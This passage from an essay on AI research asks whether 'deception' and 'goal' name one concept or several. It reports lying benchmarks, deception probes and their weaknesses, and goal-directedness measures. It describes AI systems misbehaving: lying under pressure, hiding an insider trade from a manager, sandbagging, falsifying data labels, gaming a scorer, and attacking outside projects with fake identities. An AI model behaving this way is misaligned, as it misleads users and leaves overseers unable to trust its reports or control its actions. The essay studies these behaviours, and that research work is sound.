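3. **Different tasks need different criteria.** If everybody had wanted the same thing from the concept, biologists could have kept the most useful criterion and dropped the others. But breeders, curators and biochemists use it for different tasks. Brigandt's epistemic goals explain why no group gave way.

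4. **No one criterion explains the rest.** In the early 1960s the coding sequence did explain why the other criteria had worked, so geneticists could agree on it even though Benzer had shown that the criteria disagree. It doesn't explain why a distant enhancer behaves like a gene in a cross, or why biologists count some overlapping sequences as one gene and others as two.

The fourth condition also helps explain why "element" did not split. Chemists once relied on both atomic weight and chemical behaviour to tell elements apart. In the 1910s they found atoms that differ in weight but behave almost identically chemically, so the two criteria disagreed. Atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, explained both the chemical behaviour and why weight had been a good guide for so long, and chemists adopted it as the definition of an element.

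The four conditions come from the history of the gene, so their fit with that history is weak evidence for them. The comparison with elements adds only one more case. A term that met all four conditions but kept a single meaning would count against the list, and so would a term that split even though one criterion explained all the others.

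## Is deception in AI systems one thing or several?

On a standard philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that you do not hold yourself. In a human fraud, the victim's false belief, the deceiver's lack of that belief, and the intention normally occur together, so people rarely need to ask which of them makes it deception. Researchers who study language models do need to ask, because they disagree about whether these systems have beliefs and intentions. Different groups have kept different parts of the everyday concept, depending on what they want to prevent and what they can measure.

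### Definitions and what they leave out

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" for some purpose other than saying what is true. The word "systematic" excludes accidental errors. They do not require the AI system to have beliefs or goals, because it is hard to say whether such systems literally have any. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the outcome must benefit the system itself. This brings back part of the difficulty, because applying the definition requires deciding what benefits a language model.

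Ward and colleagues, also in 2023, kept belief and intention but defined both by behaviour. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each agent decides, what it can observe and what it gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
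2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome explains its choice of policy, so that it would have accepted another policy if the outcome had been certain anyway.

Their example is a war game. S is strong with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T, having seen this, decides whether to attack. T gains a point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one. S gains two points if T does not attack, and one point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. T does best to attack only when S retreats. A weak S then has these options:

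| Weak S's action | Does T attack? | S's points |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Yes | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defend | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Retreat, if T were certain not to attack | No | 2 + 1 = 3 |

A weak S therefore defends. The last row shows that it does so to keep T from attacking, because it would retreat if peace were guaranteed. T falsely believes that S is strong, since T holds back as it would from a strong S and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type and so, by this definition, has no belief about its own strength. The third condition is therefore weaker than the ordinary idea that a deceiver knows the truth.

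The definition is exact, but applying it requires knowing how the agent would act in situations that did not occur. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible setting of a toy game by computer, but they warn that such a check may become intractable in larger, more realistic problems.

The MASK benchmark, a set of about 1,500 test cases, requires much less. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure lying, which they define as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief so that someone will accept it as true. Each case concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has four steps:

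1. The researchers give the model a prompt that puts pressure on it to state something false.
2. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model extracts the position that each reply takes on the fact.
4. If the neutral replies agree with one another but the reply under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied. If the neutral replies conflict, it has no belief and so cannot lie.

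Among the models that Ren and colleagues list, all from early 2025 or before, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but were, if anything, less honest, which supports measuring lying separately from error. The definition of lying includes intention, but the score does not measure it. Ren and colleagues say they built intention into the prompts and did not check for it. They also left out deception by omission. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six types of prompt has no belief questions, because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

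AI companies use other criteria in their system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on deceiving users that consists of two tests. One counts misleading claims in the model's final report on a coding task, such as claiming to have verified something it did not. The other gives the model a question that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and counts the final messages that fail to acknowledge this. Neither test requires evidence that the model intended to mislead. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the coding test four times as often as Astra and the search test ten times as often.

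Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI counts "deception" and "concealed uncertainty" as separate kinds of misbehaviour. The card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested for cases where a model "strategically misrepresents, omits, or conceals" important information. The card thus contains at least two working concepts of deception. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview treats non-deception as one part of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary. On that account, a model must not assert what it believes to be false or create false impressions, for example by framing.

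A hypothetical exchange shows how far these criteria diverge. A builder asks an AI assistant who sells copper pipe most cheaply today and says he will order at once. The assistant's search tool is broken, so it relies on its training data and replies that Harlow's has sold the pipe for £4.10 a metre, the lowest price it knows of. This is true, but the assistant doesn't mention the failed search, so the builder assumes the price is current and orders from Harlow's. The developers find that the assistant omits such failures in 90 of 100 similar cases, because replies without apologies earned higher ratings in training. It omits them just as often when the developers tell it that the user will order from Harlow's whatever it writes.

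| Criterion | Deception? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic inducement of false beliefs | Yes | The omission regularly misleads users, and it earned higher ratings. |
| Intention in a causal game | No | The builder's order doesn't explain the omission, which occurs even when the order is certain. |
| Contradiction of an elicited belief (MASK) | No | The statement is true, and MASK does not count omissions. |
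| Failure to acknowledge a broken search tool | Yes | The final message does not mention it. |
| Strategic omission (Apollo) | Not shown | The assistant omitted something important, but there is no evidence of a strategy. |
| Creating a false impression | Yes | The builder thinks the price is today's. |

Had the assistant added "I have just checked", MASK would count a lie, while the verdict under the causal definition would stay the same.

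### Looking for lies inside the model

These criteria could still turn out to describe one thing. If a language model enters the same internal state whenever it deceives, researchers could define deception by that state and use it to explain the other criteria, as biologists once did for the gene with the coding sequence.

Researchers use linear probes to look for an internal state that marks deception. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, commonly pairs in which they instruct the model to be honest in one example and to lie in the other. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If all lies share a direction, a probe trained on one kind of lie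 should detect the others.

Some evidence favours a signal shared across different kinds of lies. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) works without access to a model's activations. After a suspected lie, researchers asked the model a fixed set of unrelated questions, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and a simple classifier used the answers to predict whether the model had lied. Without further training, the classifier also worked on other models, on models trained to lie without a prompt, and on lies that models told to please a user or make a sale. This suggests that different lies affect a model's later answers in similar ways, although similar effects can have different causes.

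Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that they trained the probes on instructed deception and tested them on scenarios in which the model deceived without being told to. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), these tests included concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). The Apollo team's best method for separating deceptive responses from unrelated text was logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It is easier to distinguish a lie from unrelated conversation than from an honest answer in the same situation, so this comparison alone provides little evidence about a common mechanism.

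*AgentDecept* (2026) reports results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A single detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation reached an AUROC of 0.943, meaning it would score a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen neutral one about 94 per cent of the time. A probe for falsification alone reached 0.979. The combined figure is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it looks, because most of the deceptive cases were falsifications.

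A probe with a high score of this kind can still miss many deceptive records and raise many false alarms. At a threshold where 2 per cent of neutral turns set off a false alarm, the falsification probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive records. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. In a log with 10,000 neutral turns and ten deceptive records, the looser threshold would produce about 200 false alarms and catch about six of the deceptive records. The stricter one would produce about 100 false alarms and catch about two.

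The result is also limited because the researchers fed records of agents running on Google's Gemini to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detects something in how GLM processes a deceptive record, but it cannot show what state Gemini was in when it produced the record.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) gives stronger evidence of differences between lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. The benchmark groups lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. A probe trained on ordinary pairs of honest and dishonest instructions failed to detect the lies in one dataset, which was built from questions about hazardous knowledge. So did a probe that read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"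 Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them. These lies therefore leave a trace in the activations, but the other probes had evidently learned to detect something else.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors in the benchmark often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nobody could spot the lie from the transcript alone. Some of their success elsewhere may therefore come from clues in the text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that a single probe won't detect every kind of deception. The study used pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and seven pairs for non-deceptive behaviour. Another 34 pairs varied only the wording, to separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of how the prompt describes it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites similar work by Natarajan and colleagues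 (2026), who found that different types of deception can have different representations in a model, although some overlap heavily.

But a probe that fails to transfer doesn't prove that two lies have different mechanisms. With fewer examples than activations, many directions fit the training data equally well, and the probe may pick one that has nothing to do with lying:

| Response | Does it contradict what the model knows? | Did the prompt tell the model to lie? |
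|---|---|---|
| Training: honest answer | No | No |
| Training: instructed lie | Yes | Yes |
| Test: spontaneous lie | Yes | No |
| Test: an instruction to lie, then a reply that asserts nothing | No | Yes |

A probe that tracks either column will get every training example right. If it tracks the instruction, it will miss the spontaneous lie, even if both lies have the same internal cause. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a test like the last row, using inserted replies that stated no value and so could not be lies. The probes still told the instructions apart. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and attributes their differences mainly to training data. It also reports that some were presented as deception probes but effectively trained to detect lies.

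The results so far fit the view that the mechanisms behind different kinds of lie partly overlap better than the view that all lies share one universal direction or that each kind has a separate mechanism. To go further, researchers would need to know that their training and test examples really are deceptive.

### The shortage of labelled cases

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field does not have enough confirmed examples of strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A system might use this kind of deception to escape its developers' control, and a detector that has never been tested on a confirmed case is hard to trust.

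One obstacle is that simple habits can look like strategies. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining leads to playing in the garden. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. To place the dog on this scale, its owner could look sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach.

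Similar experiments are needed on AI systems. In one study, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of wording that the monitor happened not to penalise.

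Role-play is another obstacle. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it surrounded the answer with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would score this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, the larger and newer ones generally found most MASK prompts unconvincing. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

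A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen may be an honest mistake. When they instead gave it one of MASK's characters, inviting it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. These tests cannot fully distinguish a changed belief from a very persistent performance, but they show that researchers cannot assume that a belief expressed in one conversation carries over to another.

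Researchers have tried to get around these obstacles in several ways. Some study known falsehoods instead of deception, as Liars' Bench does, because a falsehood does not require a motive. Smith and colleagues reply that the same doubts about habit, role-play and changed beliefs still apply. Other researchers rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can fairly safely label its answer deceptive, and Smith and colleagues accept this for the models of 2025. But a detector tested only on such cases may fail when a model does not write down its plans. This concern has since become more pressing, because OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

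The most direct answer comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 "model organisms", models trained to have a property that researchers want to study. Each has a hidden belief that contradicts what it says. The team verified these beliefs in the chain of thought and showed that they carried over to tasks outside the training. This answers the objection that training a model to hold a belief doesn't guarantee that it does. The lies are confirmed, but because the researchers planted the beliefs, none of the models came to deceive for reasons of its own.

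Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of which were probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All four were better at detecting prompt-induced lies in more capable models. They still concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Testing with better labels has revealed weaknesses in the detectors that easier tests missed.

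Agents provide further evidence because their actions can contradict their words. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and the computer's log shows that it did not, we can call the report false without a theory of belief. OpenAI's coding test counts such reports. The log cannot establish why the agent made the claim, so it is enough for OpenAI's criterion but not for Smith and colleagues' criterion.

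### Words borrowed from psychology

Another group at the AI Security Institute argues that researchers use words like "deception" too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people took this as proof that she could compose phrases. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

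Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes, missing controls and weak theory in the AI literature. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers, and it did. They presented this as a warning about sandbagging, although it may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and treat it as sinister when the model sometimes follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that must recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

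They accept mental terms but demand that researchers show what each one implies. A deceiver, for example, must mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts, and they advise caution when an experiment cannot establish both. Their condition for "pretending" is harder to meet, since they argue that the word may not apply to a system that can play any number of characters and has no fixed identity of its own.

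Smith and colleagues defend mental terms on practical grounds, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has one. For example, a programmer who notices that an assistant "thinks" he is using a different software tool will correct the prompt, and the assistant's answers will usually improve. Smith and colleagues also point out that researchers could hardly discuss strategic deception without such terms. These are good reasons to keep the terms, but they don't justify every use of them. Smith and colleagues admit that predicting behaviour this way works less well for language models than for animals, whose basic drives we know and whose beliefs change less with context.

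Park and colleagues had already given a different answer, that arguments over definitions are little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust. They are right about the harm, but preventing it still requires knowing the cause. For example, better tool reports might correct the habit of the builder's assistant but would do little against a system that planned to mislead its users.

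Some recent tests meet the demand for counts and controls. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 control runs, whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none. If the explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 cases falling in the first group would have been about 1 in 129 million. Random error is therefore unlikely to account for the difference, but carelessness might, since a careless model might also take more care after reading about the harm.

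The problem of role-play remains even in the most alarming cases. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes went beyond its task and attacked outside software projects, including by creating fake identities to deceive developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra acted this way only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, it was not trying to fool anyone in the exercise.

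### Deception and the four conditions

"Deception" roughly meets the first of the four conditions for splitting, that several criteria agree on early cases. In a well-known scenario by Scheurer and colleagues, a model acting as a stock trader used an illegal tip, wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit this, and then gave its manager another explanation. That explanation fits three criteria for deception, since it was misleading, contradicted the model's own record, and was apparently meant to hide the trade. Smith and colleagues ask whether the model was just playing a part, so the criteria agree only if we take the scenario at face value.

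Researchers using new methods have also found cases where the criteria give different results. In one, from an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, a user says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Smith and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 frequently gave the wrong letter and then added that it had done so to obstruct him. The letter is a lie under MASK's rule, which compares statement with belief, but it is not deception under any definition that requires an attempt to mislead, because the model announced what it had done.

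The tasks differ too. OpenAI needs final reports that people supervising a model can rely on, and a false report is harmful whatever produced it. Benchmark designers need a rule that a computer can apply to thousands of replies. Researchers who worry about a system that works against its developers need to separate strategies from habits, because ordinary testing can find and correct a habit, while a strategic system may try to defeat the test.

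Whether one criterion can explain the rest is still undecided. A strong candidate would be an internal state that is present in every kind of confirmed lie and absent when a model only plays a role or reads an instruction to lie. Changing that state should also change whether the model lies. This last requirement is separate from detection, because *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that what detects deception in a model can differ from what controls it.

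Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They also describe how a real pattern in behaviour might have no common cause inside the system. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, although no part of the program represents such attacks and it finds each one through a fresh search of possible moves. Deception in a language model could likewise lack a common cause. Strategic deception might still have its own mechanism. Researchers could then keep the word "deception" for that kind and find other names for habits and omissions, much as geneticists kept "gene" for Benzer's unit of function.

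## Is an AI system's goal one thing or several?

To identify strategic deception, researchers also have to say what the system's goal is. They use the word in at least four senses.

| Sense | What the goal is | How researchers find it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What a user or developer asks the system to do | They read the prompt. |
| Training reward | Whatever earns the system a high score in training | They read the program that calculates the score. |
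| Best-fitting utility function | The preferences that best predict what the system does | They observe it in many situations. |
| Steering representation | A state inside the system that directs its behaviour | They decode its activations, then change them and see whether it acts differently. |

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system acts as though it prefers. If an assistant does what users ask, and its training rewarded exactly that, there is little reason to separate the senses of "goal".

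### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program whose best-fitting utility function differed from its training reward. The program played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still went to the end of the level but missed the coin.

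Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The program was still skilled, and the reward was correct. But "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had led to the same moves in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

Varying the coin's position during training made the problem rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that placing the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the program to learn to collect coins anywhere. This remedy is easy for people who already know which two goals their training data fails to distinguish. It's much harder to apply to a language model, whose developers may not have thought of the second goal.

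The test also leaves the program's goal partly open. The program's behaviour rules out "get the coin" but fits both "reach the wall" and "keep moving right". Researchers would need levels with the wall somewhere else to tell these two goals apart.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

Some systems do not need a goal to explain what they do. A stone's fall is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, whereas a strong Go program is easier to predict by supposing that it wants to win than by studying its weights. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea of Dennett's into a calculation. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it better, and an agent if a goal does. They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons:

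1. They calculated how probable the triangle's moves would be if it were a device whose next move depends only on its last move and the square in front of it. They averaged over all such rules.
2. They calculated how probable the same moves would be if it were an agent heading for one of the balloons, with some chance of a mistake at each step.
3. They started from even odds and applied Bayes' rule:

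P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
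| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon it led to was hard to reach by accident. A clumsy system can therefore still count as an agent.

On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. These moves favour an agent over a device by about 700 trillion to one if an agent may change its goal, but favour a device by about a trillion to one if an agent's goal has to stay the same. Both calculations use the same path, so whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on whether the observer allows agents to change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

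MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular utility function. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what the system will do. One supposes that it pursues the utility function with some degree of reliability, and is otherwise as random as possible. The other is a blind guess. For a single decision,

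MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(a) − ln(1/n)], where P_β(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b)).

Here *a* is the action the system takes, *n* is the number of actions available to it, and E is the average over its behaviour. U is the expected utility of an action, and the sum runs over all *n* actions *b*. β is reliability. When β is zero, the predicted system is equally likely to take any action, and when β is large, it almost always takes the best one. For a series of decisions, the terms are added together.

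In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. The prediction fits best when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. Then e^β is 2 and e^(−β) is ½, so the predicted chance of moving towards the cheese is 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
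3. A blind guess between two actions scores ln ½ = −0.69.
4. MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80 per cent of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

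The same formula shows what happened in CoinRun. In an invented version with a single choice, the program always goes right.

| Position of the coin | MEG for "get the coin" | MEG for "go to the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Test: on the left half the time | 0 | 0.69 |

No amount of data from training would have separated the two goals.

MacDermott and colleagues found a subtler gap between reward and utility in a grid where the agent earns points for reaching a goal area. They enlarged the area from one square to several and calculated MEG for agents that played perfectly. The score for the true reward fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by chance. But the agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their moves better than the true reward did. Even a system that maximises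 its training reward may therefore look as though it has a narrower goal.

The result also depends heavily on which outcomes researchers consider. If a system's "goal" can be to take exactly the actions it takes, any system that never varies its response gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. But if researchers leave out the outcome that matters, the score will be misleadingly low.

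Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow, and may want it now or for later. In their view, a measure describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. This objection is strongest when researchers have seen the system in only a few situations. They can offer the mouse yellow wax or put the cheese out of reach until tomorrow, and each test rules out some possible goals. Tests can't rule out every alternative, but they may not need to. Researchers can predict whether a program will collect misplaced coins without knowing whether it seeks the wall or the right-hand side.

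### Trying hard at the task

MEG gives a low score to a system that tries hard and fails because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by asking how much of it a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers asked it only to find the height of a block, then used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and two models both build towers of 16 cm. If the first could have reached 17 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. If 16 cm is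 the best the second can do, its score is 1. MEG would give both models the same score if they made the same choices.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

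The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. The score also mostly agreed with two other measures, how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and how many measurements it took when measuring was its only job. However, the three Gemini models did not fit the pattern for the falling tower, which matters in such a small sample.

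All of these tests concern the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be neglecting its instruction because it is pursuing what its training rewarded. It would score low for the goal in the prompt but might score high for the goal rewarded in training.

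### Steady preferences and erratic failures

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports tests for language models' own preferences. The models compared outcomes, and the researchers checked whether their choices formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no utility function can reproduce. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. Larger models had fewer cycles, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes the fitted utility functions as Thurstonian, meaning each outcome has an average utility with some random variation around it.

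These results are evidence that one utility function can summarise a large model's choices. By themselves, they do not show that the model acts on the same preferences when performing a task.

A study of how models fail seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

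error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. A system that should pay £100 but always pays £90 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A second system that pays £90 and £110 equally often has no bias and a variance of 100. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, but only the first system seems to be pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

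They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer attempts were also less coherent when a model answered the same question many times, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the result. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

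A model can be more incoherent than another and still perform better. In a hypothetical case, a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15. The large model is lower on both measures, but its incoherence is 75 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the small one.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks give only limited support for this, because each had a clear right answer and, as they say, the training objective was probably not at fault. They worry that bias would dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The program that always ran past the coin had an error-incoherence near zero.

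The two findings are compatible. *Utility Engineering* measures whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues measure whether it repeats its mistakes. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail at a long programming task in a different way each time. So "coherence" covers at least two working concepts too, and anyone who claims that larger models have more coherent goals needs to specify which one they mean.

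### Looking for the goal inside the model

If a model has a representation that steers its behaviour, researchers might define the model's goal by that representation and stop arguing over which utility function fits best. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model. They asked the model to reach a goal square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls.

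Arghal and colleagues first studied the model's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction. But in grids without a door, where the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a utility function that gives some value to keys would predict its moves better than the instruction does.

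They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe built from a small neural network identified 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but on average they placed the goal less than two squares from its true position.

Arghal and colleagues used the maps to test whether the model's wrong moves fitted what it "believed". On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. This is plausible, but the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall, with about 87 per cent of them right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one. The maps predicted moves better when the researchers allowed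 several possible positions for the model and its goal, though this also gives a move more ways to count as right.

It is also unclear whether the representation controls the model's moves. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing a single layer had no effect at the token positions where the probes had worked. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or just before the model names its move. Replacing everything the model has computed from the description is much like giving it another description. So the model uses the goal's position, but nobody has found a separate part of the model that represents the goal and directs its moves.

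Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a part exists. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks can store the same solution in very different arrangements of weights, and a probe usually reads the activations of one network. They also cite a more relevant finding from neuroscience, by El-Gaby and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that brain cells in mice track how far the animal has progressed through a task. A mouse may therefore reach a goal without representing it explicitly, and a language model might do the same.

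### What were OpenAI's agents after?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying why. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the company noze, reports that in METR's reconstruction the agents wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. METR thought this explained the attack better than an attempt to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

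The four senses of "goal" give different answers here.

| Sense | The agents' goal |
|---|---|
| Instruction | To solve the tasks in the test |
| Training reward | Not established. Training may have rewarded high scores however the agents got them. |
| Best-fitting utility function | To have the scorer accept their results |
| Steering representation | Not established. What the agents wrote is indirect evidence. |

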